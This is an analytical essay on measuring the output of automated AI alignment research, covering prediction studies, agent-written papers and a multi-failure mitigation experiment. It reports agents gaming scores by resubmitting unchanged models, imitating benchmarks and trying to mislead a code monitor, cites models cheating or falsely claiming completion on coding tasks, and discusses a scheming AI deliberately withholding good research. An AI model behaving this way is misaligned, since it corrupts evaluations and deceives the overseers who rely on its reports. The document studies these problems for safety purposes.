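Experts could save a lot of effort if they could recognise good research before anyone carried it out. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 natural language processing researchers to predict which of two ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five people judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could be between about 35% and 63%.

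Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. So it is more likely that the experts had little shared view of what works than that they shared a mistaken one.

A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs did better, scoring 64.4% on the same pairs and 77% on a larger set. Models without this training did no better than chance. More recent models need less of this training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), five models predicted how 269 proposed changes would affect scores on eight machine-learning tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of ideas. It predicted the size of the change less well,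 with an R² of 0.49, meaning that its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results. The models showed no preference for ideas they had proposed themselves.

All five models underestimated large changes. When the score rose by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a rise of about 1.2. This wouldn't change the shape of returns if every gain shrank by the same proportion. But the quality of predictions varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. If a team moved to a field where its AI judge predicts less well, its measured gains could shrink even if its real gains didn't.

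Experience seems to improve these judgments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found that giving models records of past experiments raised the rank correlation of their rankings of new experiments in the same setting by 0.27. But these studies all concern ideas with measurable results, and there is no equivalent record of which conceptual questions turned out to be the right ones to ask.

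### Two papers by AI agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used expert judgment to measure what AI agents can do without a score to aim for. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was how to describe and control a language model's "personas", and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using AI models, and additional computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

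| Criterion | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Both papers got the same grade for significance but different overall grades, so an overall score can't stand in for importance.

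The agents handled all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing most problems with their computers. They began with hypotheses that the original authors found reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents were highly productive as measured by the number of experiments, but they produced no accepted papers, although the graders found some minor results interesting.

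Each agent also had AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. On the tabular data question, ten rounds of revision each ended in a "weak reject", because the agent responded to basic objections by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. By that measure, returns to the extra rounds were zero. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers deserved rejection, so they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

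The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These are sources of bias, but they probably didn't decide the outcome, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections and both papers broke the conference's page limit. A second attempt at the tabular data question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Newer models may do better, and two papers are too few to support a general conclusion about automated research.

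Expert grades are also too few to estimate returns, since each run has only one, given at the end. To see how quality changes with effort, the graders would need to assess drafts from, say, the second, fourth and sixth days without knowing which day each draft came from, which would roughly triple their work.

### The case for relying on judgment

Despite these faults, expert judgment may be the only way to credit some kinds of research. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly automating the technical work of alignment, and that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. For example, researchers who study personas have to decide whether a persona is a cluster in a model's internal activity, a hidden variable, or a stable pattern that its behaviour tends to return to. Their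 choice determines which benchmarks are worth building, but choosing well doesn't raise a score on any benchmark.

Africa expected AI to suggest formalisations and perhaps double researchers' productivity at this work, but not to replace human judgment about formalisations within 18 months. He also argues that good direction-setting becomes more valuable as experiments get cheaper. If choosing a better question raises the value of each experiment from one unit to two, the choice adds 100 units to a programme of 100 experiments and 10,000 units to a programme of 10,000. A count of experiments would leave out this contribution by the person who chose the question.

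He isn't certain of this. He reports that some optimists think such judgments may be unnecessary, because developers could establish safety by combining many independent pieces of ordinary evidence. He also allows that AI might be able to reproduce research taste by searching through possibilities. Kirgis and colleagues' study fits his account, since its agents were good at engineering and poor at judgment, but he appears to have graded one of the two papers himself.

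The claim that senior researchers' judgment is scarce and valuable is also circular, because it comes from senior researchers. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, distinguishes research that is good because it works from research that is good because good researchers say so. The first test is better, but nobody can yet apply it to methods for aligning a superintelligence. The second requires identifying the good researchers, which other researchers also do, so researchers could agree about their field's progress and still be wrong.

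### Standards that move

Reviewers may also change their standards as they read more. If they always give an average paper 5 out of 10, their scores won't show any improvement in the field, just as a fixed acceptance rate wouldn't. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no clear change in the consistency of NeurIPS reviews between 2014 and 2021, although submissions grew more than fivefold. But stable consistency doesn't show that the standard stayed the same, because two committees can both become stricter and still agree.

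Asking the same experts to compare old and new work, as Collison and Nielsen did, avoids this problem. The experts should see the papers in random order without dates, though they may recognise the famous ones.

### When reviewers run out of time

Careful expert judgments are slow to collect. Kirgis and colleagues' experts took days to grade each agent-written paper, which is why the study covered only two papers. Comparisons are quicker, at about nine minutes each for Wen, Si and colleagues' experts, but comparing every pair among 100 results would still take about 750 hours. A sorting procedure that chose each comparison carefully would reduce this to about 100 hours, but only if experts never made mistakes.

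This limit alone can make returns appear to fall. Suppose each paper takes agents 20 hours, one paper in ten is important, and experts have time to review five papers a week.

| Agent-hours per week | Papers written | Papers reviewed | Important papers written | Important papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

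The agents' work has constant returns. But if output is counted as papers that experts have judged important, measured returns drop to zero after the first 100 hours.

An AI judge could choose which papers the experts read. If it selected 80% of important papers and 20% of the rest, it would narrow 100 papers, 10 of them important, to 26, of which eight would be important. The experts' five weekly reviews would then find about 1.5 important papers instead of 0.5. Using more agents would not raise that figure further unless the AI judge also got better.

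#### Judging the process instead

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a paper, and evaluating the process that produced it, such as an AI system and its training. Experts can evaluate an output by reading it, possibly with help from other AI systems. He considers it an open question how much that help can improve evaluation, and doubts that it would let an average crowdworker assess new work in string theory. To evaluate a process, researchers would test an AI on tasks where they can grade its work well, and study whether it behaves the same way on tasks where they can't. Most real evaluation combines the two. For example, a reader may trust a result partly because of the author's record.

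If a process is reliable enough, experts could review a random sample of its papers instead of all of them, such as 50 out of 1,000. If ten of the 50 were important, the laboratory could estimate that about 200 of the 1,000 were, with a margin of error of about 110 either way. Fifty reviews would also be enough for 10,000 papers, so the limit on reviewers' time would no longer make returns appear to fall. The laboratory could also compare equal samples of early and late work to find out whether the research itself was getting worse.

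Sampling works best when many papers are of moderate value. If most of the value is in one of the 1,000 papers, a sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including it. Carlsmith also warns that a scheming AI, meaning one that hides its aims in order to gain power, could deliberately withhold good research. Experts would then correctly judge its papers to be mediocre, and an estimate based on their grades would show poor returns even though the AI could have done much better.

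## One automated research experiment measured in several units

Most studies report their output in one or two units, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports enough units to compare what the same hours of work produced in each. It first appeared in August 2026 under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The study follows Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, but the agents had ten problems instead of one. These included sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants.

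### How the experiment worked

For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model with two to seven billion parameters and plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the literature. Then five automated alignment researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel until their scores stopped rising or 48 hours had passed.

Each agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or on text from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it to a forum that all five agents could read.

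The score was the geometric mean of the share of headroom closed on three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks scored zero, so agents couldn't do well by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

Methods also had to pass a capability check on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. This rule let through some fairly large losses. All ten reported methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

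Finally, the researchers used a held-out benchmark for each failure to choose among the leading methods. They tested the chosen method with Petri, the automated auditing tool, and on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

### The human baseline

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each method. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven. On jailbreaks it closed 67% of the headroom, compared with 10% for the best human method, and on sycophancy 26%, compared with 12%. The gap was smaller on deception, where Anthropic puts the agents' best method 20% ahead of the best human one.

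A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, or about 32 agent-hours. At the study's figure of $4 an hour per agent, that is about $130, while one human idea cost up to $1,200. The $130 excludes the cost of the GPUs and the literature survey. The 6.4-hour average also includes reward hacking, where the agents took no time because every human idea had scored zero.

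Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted a plan and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise their methods after every result. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. A fairer test would either let the humans revise their ideas too or compare their plans with the agents' first attempts. The researchers suggest that the results support a division of labour, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

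The experiment also included 30 new teams that each started from a human idea and 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. People had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks for both groups, and both had the same kind of literature survey, so the result concerns only the choice of method for a problem that somebody else has defined. It therefore doesn't contradict Africa's view that choosing directions is the scarce skill in alignment research.

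### The same work in eight units

| Output measure | Result | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Methods written up | 1,601 | Probably close to straight, since every method had the same training time |
| Variety of method families | About half the maximum | Flat, falling slightly |
| Best benchmark score | 26% to 96% of headroom closed | Flattening |
| Held-out score | Better than the untrained model on all ten failures | Only an endpoint, so no returns curve |
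| Petri score, one failure at a time | From 7.5 to 5.7 for deception and from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection (lower is safer) | Flattening against leaderboard rank, but no curve against hours |
| Petri score, ten failures at once | 22% and 39% of headroom closed on two larger models | Flattening |
| AI-judged novelty | 36 out of 100 for winning methods, 42 for human ideas | Only an endpoint, so no returns curve |
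| Closeness to a production model | 65% of the gap closed, against 72% for the released model | Probably flattening |

None of these curves steepens in the unit that the researchers used.

#### Methods and families of method

Fifty agents working for 48 hours would use 2,400 agent-hours, so each write-up took at most about 1.5 agent-hours and $6 of model use. The number of methods depends on what qualifies as one. The researchers categorised 1,601 methods, but their plots of scores for the same ten failures contain 1,660. In a separate test on jailbreaks, agents proposed 1,188 methods and trained 453 of them.

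A person would struggle to check how many of these methods are really different. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled sets of proposed changes. Researchers who read through the logs often formed mistaken impressions.

Chen and colleagues had a model sort the methods for each failure into seven to ten families. They measured variety by Shannon entropy, which is zero when all recent methods belong to one family and highest when they are spread evenly across families. Entropy stayed at about half its maximum and fell slightly as scores rose. For a failure with eight families, half the maximum is about as much variety as three families used equally.

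On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The team working on this problem produced almost no new families after its first few methods, yet it eventually closed 26% of the headroom. The improvement came from differences between methods in the same family. When the researchers allowed only ordinary supervised training, the best methods closed 4.5% to 6.0%. Letting agents also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the winning method first altered the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic. Counting families doesn't capture these differences because the categories are too broad.

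In the jailbreak experiment, giving each of a team's five agents a different human idea to start from didn't improve results. These teams began with the equivalent of 3.7 families in equal use, compared with 2.8 for teams whose agents shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the weak-to-strong experiment, assigning different directions did produce faster progress and a higher final score, so how much duplication hurts results seems to depend on the task.

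#### Benchmark scores

On average, a run reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its methods, although Chen and colleagues describe the scores as climbing steadily. The other three quarters added the remaining 20%, so an early method contributed about 12 times as much as a later one on average. On sycophancy, the first 150 methods closed 23.3% of the headroom, and the next 71 added about three percentage points.

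The stopping rule partly explains this shape. A team could stop when its score levelled off, so some runs were bound to end with a flat stretch.

Random search would produce a similar curve. If the agents learned nothing, and each method's score was a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero, the best of 37 draws would be about 2.1 standard deviations above zero on average, and the best of 150 about 2.6. The best score after a quarter of the draws would therefore be about 80% of the final best score, as it was in the experiment. The agents probably did learn, since later methods tended to score higher, but we can't tell this from the curve of best scores alone.

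Rescaling can reverse the shape for some failures. The next table assumes that three of the runs followed the average pattern, reaching 80% of their final score by the end of the first quarter, and treats each score as if it came from a single benchmark. Each cell gives the gain in the first quarter, then the average gain per later quarter. Uses per failure start at 1 for the untrained model.

| Failure | Final headroom closed | Percentage points | Halvings of the gap | Uses per failure |
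|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 77, then 6 | 2.1, then 0.8 | 3.3, then 6.9 |
| Deception | 82% | 66, then 5 | 1.5, then 0.3 | 1.9, then 0.9 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 21, then 2 | 0.34, then 0.03 | 0.26, then 0.03 |

Returns diminish in every unit for deception and sycophancy. For reward hacking, they diminish in points and halvings but rise in uses per failure, because the final score is so close to perfect. The finding of diminishing returns is therefore fairly robust for the two harder failures, but it depends on the unit for reward hacking, the easiest of the three.

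#### Scores on tests the agents didn't optimise

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is good evidence that the agents' methods did more than exploit particular tests. But the researchers report held-out scores only for finished methods, so we can't tell from those scores whether the second day's work generalised as well as the first day's.

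A single held-out test can also mislead. In one experiment, agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in its data, with only one benchmark to optimise. Their winning method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark and 69% on the usual held-out one, which suggested that it generalised very well. But on two other benchmarks that the agents hadn't optimised, it closed 2% and −12%. When three teams each optimised a different jailbreak benchmark, the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the headroom on its own benchmark, but the winners' average change on benchmarks they hadn't optimised was close to zero. The measured output of the same research therefore ranged from very high to almost nothing, depending on the benchmark.

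For two failures, the researchers ran Petri on methods from the bottom, lower part, middle and top of the leaderboard. A judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The top methods did almost no better than the middle ones on either failure. The worst method for reducing deception had a positive benchmark score but made the model more deceptive in the audit.

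Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for the levelling off. The benchmarks may be unable to produce any more improvement in the audit, the small models may have reached the safest behaviour they can manage, or the audit score may rise with the logarithm of the benchmark score and so only look flat. They say four methods per failure are too few to tell which is right. The audit scores are also on an ordinal scale, so a fall from 8 to 7 need not mean as much change as a fall from 3 to 2. Leaderboard rank doesn't measure effort, so even a clear curve in this table wouldn't show the returns to hours worked.

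#### A week of work on ten failures at once

The researchers plotted results against hours for larger models. Twelve agents spent seven days reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in GLM-4-32B, and another twelve did the same with Qwen2.5-72B. In these runs, the agents optimised Petri scores directly. The researchers combined the headroom closed on each kind of behaviour into one score, with a penalty for any that didn't improve.

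| Time | GLM-4-32B | Gain per hour | Qwen2.5-72B | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 0.27 | 20.2 | 0.73 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 0.02 | 38.7 | 0.38 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 0.04 | 38.7 | 0 |

Both curves flatten, but neither was easy to forecast. After three days, a manager would have had good reason to stop work on the first model and continue with the second. The first then gained another three points, while the second gained nothing from 112 further attempts.

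The measured output also depends on which side effects are acceptable. The highest-scoring attempt on the first model reached 48.0, more than double the reported best, but the researchers rejected it because it refused more harmless requests than the untrained model did. Of the 73 rejected attempts on that model, 69 failed for this reason. The best accepted attempt only just passed the same check, so a slightly stricter limit would have lowered the week's measured output.

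#### Novelty

AI judges rated each idea from 1 to 100 for how surprising it was, given the existing literature. Human ideas averaged 42, typical agent ideas 33 and the agents' winning methods 36. The agents' methods were rated less novel than the humans' but scored higher on the benchmarks.

The researchers then ran two more searches in which agents could train only methods that a judge rated above 60.

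| Failure | Novelty of the winner | Benchmark score | Petri result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 → 64 | 23% → 34% | Worse |
| Power seeking | 42 → 66 | 41% → 41% | Much better |

Demanding novelty raised the benchmark score for sycophancy but worsened the Petri audit result. For power seeking, it left the benchmark score unchanged and improved the audit result a lot. Someone measuring output would therefore conclude that novelty had helped only with sycophancy if they used the benchmark, or only with power seeking if they used Petri. With one run per failure, chance could explain either result.

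#### Closeness to a production model

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

By this measure, the agent achieved 90% as much as production training. Measured in halvings of the gap, it achieved 82% as much, and the gap that remained was 25% larger for its model than for the released model. Anthropic says the agent "quickly" found a method that closed most of the distance to the released model, which suggests that the later hours added less.

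This is the most practically relevant result, but the comparison probably favours the agent because it optimised for this particular audit, whereas production training has to serve many other purposes. The researchers caution that the result covers only the ten failures they measured and doesn't apply directly to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

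### Cheating and the change of title

A monitor flagged attempted cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs of individual methods, or 2.4%. In 26 runs, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan (some attempts fell into more than one category). Only one flagged method, a resubmission that scored well by chance, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

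Removing these 39 would slightly reduce the count of methods and leave the best scores unchanged. However, the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the scoring or choose its runs selectively.

The later version of the study makes narrower claims, though its main results are the same. In the title, "Reliably Mitigate" became "Mitigate Well-characterized", and the abstract now says that the methods "largely" preserve capability. The first version said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version says that benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance decide this. That is more accurate, because people chose and checked the benchmarks and an AI judge scored some of the answers.

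The new title also clarifies which research the results describe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about tasks that people find hard to supervise, where convincing research may contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided such tasks, so their curves cannot be used to predict returns on them.

### Turning the runs into an estimate of returns

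The experiment shows that agents can substantially reduce several well-defined failures in small models, and that much of the improvement carries over to tests they didn't optimise for. It also gives decent evidence that most of the gain in benchmark score comes early. But the researchers weren't trying to estimate returns to effort, and several of their choices make those returns hard to estimate from the results.

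Every main team had five agents, so the results can't show how much more agents would add. The closest evidence is a sycophancy run without the shared forum, which scored 17.1% after 150 methods, compared with 23.3% with the forum. This suggests that agents benefit from seeing each other's work, but each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs differed by more than 6.2 points.

The choice of problems probably makes returns look better than they would on other problems. For each failure, the researchers selected the model with the most room to improve, and agents learned whether a method worked after about half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when a deployed agent works for days. If each test took two days, a team could make very few attempts in the period in which these teams had time to make about 150.

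Some of the missing evidence would take few resources to collect. The agents posted their code with each result, so someone could take the leading method after a tenth, a quarter, half and all of each run, retrain it and audit it. For ten failures, this would require 40 training runs of about 30 minutes each, or 20 GPU-hours, plus 4,000 Petri conversations at the leaderboard test's rate of 100 per method. The results would give a curve of audit results against effort for a team of five, but wouldn't show the effect of adding agents.

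## From research output to reduced risk

People fund alignment research to make serious harm less likely, to learn whether a system is safe enough to use, or to have safeguards ready before more capable systems arrive. An audit score, such as a Petri score, would still be a proxy for these goals, meaning a measurable stand-in, even if it improved with every hour of work.

### Three targets

Suppose a company believes its new model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, but would put the chance at 5% if it assessed the evidence properly. Three teams each spend 1,000 hours on alignment research.

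- Team A fixes a flaw, which cuts the chance of harm from 5% to 3%.
- Team B doesn't change the model but finds that the chance is 5%, not 1%.
- Team C cuts the time needed to build safeguards for the next model from ten months to eight.

If the goal is to lower the probability of harm, team A has produced a reduction of two percentage points and the other teams have produced nothing yet. If the harm is equally bad in each case, percentage points are a good unit, because a fall from 5% to 3% prevents as much expected harm as a fall from 3% to 1%. Measuring output by the number of times the probability halves would make the second fall count about twice as much as the first.

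If the target is well-founded confidence, only team B produced anything. An assessor is calibrated if, for example, 5% of the models they give a 5% chance of causing harm go on to cause it. But if one model in ten is unsafe, an assessor who gives every model a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing between them. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, reflects both calibration and the ability to tell safe models from unsafe ones. This assessor would score 0.09, while one who gave every unsafe model a 100% chance and every safe model 0% would score 0. Calculating the score from real outcomes would mean waiting for models to cause harm, so in practice the miss rate on planted flaws has to be used instead.

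If the target is keeping pace with capabilities, team C's output is the two months it saved. Whether that is enough depends on how much capabilities research has also sped up. Suppose AI agents cut the time between the company's model generations from 12 months to six. The team's safeguards used to take ten months and were ready two months early. Now the team works 25% faster and finishes them in eight months, but that is two months late. If it can work on only one generation at a time, it falls another two months behind with each release.

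### How convincing research could mislead

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are mainly concerned with confidence. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents researches how to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. They argue that this plan could fail catastrophically even if no agent tries to sabotage it:

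1. The plan needs an assessment that is calibrated and shows low risk.
2. Producing one involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. Researchers must decide what results on proxies imply about a model's real behaviour, and must combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may be related.
3. The research and the assessment will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether the work is done by people or by agents trained on people's judgments.
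4. Errors in agents' work will be harder to spot than errors in human work.
5. Researchers can't rely on trial and error to correct them, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

A company could therefore have a large body of persuasive research and wrongly believe that its model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this from failing to find any solution, in which case the company would at least know it had failed.

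People do misjudge research for long periods. Most 19th-century physicists accepted that light travelled through an invisible aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to abandon the idea. They were able to correct the mistake because they could test their theories safely and try again.

The evidence about current agents is less direct. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that agents can produce false work, but they only cover errors that somebody caught, and uncaught errors can't be counted directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest estimating the miss rate for research errors by having one team get an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them.

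For unnoticed errors to lead to a dangerous release, they must also understate the risk. Some will overstate it and merely delay a safe model. But a company that keeps commissioning research until an assessment shows low risk will tend to stop at an assessment that understates it, for the same reason that the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

#### Why agents' errors might be harder to spot

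One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. Suppose agents make 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. If reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, they catch 74 and miss 26. If training then removes errors in the same proportions, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain, of which reviewers catch 9 and miss 17. The number of errors caught has fallen by a factor of eight but the number missed by only a third, so judging the research by the errors caught makes its improvement look much larger than it is.

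Bowkis and colleagues give four more reasons. Agents may make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. They may produce more research than people can review carefully. Their arguments may eventually become too hard for people to follow. And agents that share the same training may make the same mistakes.

A reviewer may overlook unfamiliar mistakes, but a person who repeats the experiment from scratch is unlikely to make them, so comparing human and AI work could reveal more mistakes than comparing two pieces of AI work. Shared mistakes are more worrying because producing more research doesn't remove them.

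### What a thousand correlated results are worth

Suppose n results estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model deceives its users. Each has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent results would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent results that would be just as informative:

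m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

| Results | Equivalent independent results if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.99 | 99.0 |

If every result takes the same effort, returns are constant when output is measured in papers. But if the results have a correlation of 0.1, the last 900 of the first 1,000 papers add less evidence than one independent result. For a correlation of ρ, the total always stays below 1/ρ independent results, which is 10 in this case. Ten independent results are therefore better than any number of these correlated ones, and no order-preserving rescaling can change that ranking. Reducing the correlation is more useful than adding papers, since at a correlation of 0.05, 100 results are worth 16.8 independent ones, more than any number could provide at 0.1.

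Nobody knows the correlation for alignment research, and a single number may not describe how the papers are related. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be related even if no two of them are correlated. The relationships can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

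#### Ten papers with one assumption

They give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. As an invented illustration of how much this could matter, suppose a paper gives a favourable result 80% of the time if the model is safe and 40% of the time if it isn't. Each favourable paper then doubles the odds that the model is safe. Starting from even odds, ten favourable papers give odds of 1,024 to 1, or about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe.

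Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers come out favourable 80% of the time even for an unsafe model. The odds after ten favourable papers are

1 / (0.9/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 9.9 to 1,

which means a 9.2% chance that the model is unsafe. Ninety more favourable papers would lower this only to 9.1%. Each paper may be perfectly sound given its assumption, yet someone who treated them as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90.

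A company could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would make it easier to follow how they relate, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose instead that agents periodically carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large collection of papers. One could score these studies by how well another agent can predict the collection's conclusions from them alone. This would reduce the reading, but the new studies could easily repeat an assumption shared by the whole collection.

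### Do well-measured failures escape the problem?

Chen and colleagues reply that automation is comparatively safe when benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a fix works. An agent's persuasive paper about sycophancy won't stop the model from agreeing with a user's false belief on a test. This is a good reply for the failures they studied.

Someone still has to judge what a benchmark result implies about a model in use. Chen and colleagues call their own evaluations only proxies for how a model behaves in use. A company that fixed ten measured failures would still need to combine those results into a view of the whole model.

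Carlsmith is more optimistic about empirical alignment research in general, because he thinks much of it resembles normal science, which people evaluate fairly well. Other fields also need to evaluate AI-written research, so they will be working on the problem too. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that agents leave extensive logs and that companies can monitor the agents continuously, which would be unacceptable for human staff. An error in an agent's experiment may therefore be easier to trace than one in a person's.

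These are reasons to expect reviewers to catch many errors in individual studies, but they are less reassuring about errors that are correlated across studies. Some optimists hope to combine many pieces of ordinary evidence, which works only to the extent that the pieces are independent.

### The failure nobody fixed

There is also the matter of failures that no benchmark covers. Suppose a model could cause serious harm in five independent ways, each with a probability of 10%. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Researchers have good tests for four of the five. Each round of work costs the same and cuts the probability of those four by a factor of ten, so the total risk becomes

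1 − (1 − p)^4 × 0.9,

where p is the probability of each of the four.

| Rounds of work | Each of the four measured failures | Fifth failure | Total risk | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 41.0% | |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 13.5% | 27.4 points |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.4% | 3.2 points |
| 3 | 0.01% | 10% | 10.0% | 0.3 points |

Returns are constant when measured by proportional improvement on the four benchmarks, but they almost disappear after the first round when measured by total risk. If the researchers had instead used the second round to reduce the probability of the fifth failure to 1%, total risk would have fallen by 8.6 points, to 4.9%.

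If the failures tended to happen together, the starting risk would be lower than 41%, but total risk still could not fall below the 10% from the fifth failure. After two rounds, it must lie between 10% and 10.4%, however the failures are related.

The geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used discourages this kind of neglect, but it can't include a failure that has no benchmark. They acknowledge that some failures will be new, or too minor in weaker models for anyone to have measured them. Their suggestions include training a model to forecast each generation's failures from what researchers knew about the previous one, and automatically turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. By the arithmetic above, a new test for the fifth failure could be worth more than any further improvement on the other four, even though building it wouldn't raise any existing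 score.

### Is there an alignment counterpart to compute efficiency?

Capabilities researchers can avoid many arguments about units by fixing the result and measuring the resources needed to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. As a simple example, they use the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Because the level of performance is fixed, rescaling the performance measure wouldn't change this figure.

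Even this measure depends on which result one holds fixed. Earlier work cited by Chan and colleagues found that transformers, the design behind current language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale of training and 26 times as efficient at a scale 30 times larger. Chan and colleagues also note that the resources needed to reach a given level of performance can fall while the best achievable performance stays the same.

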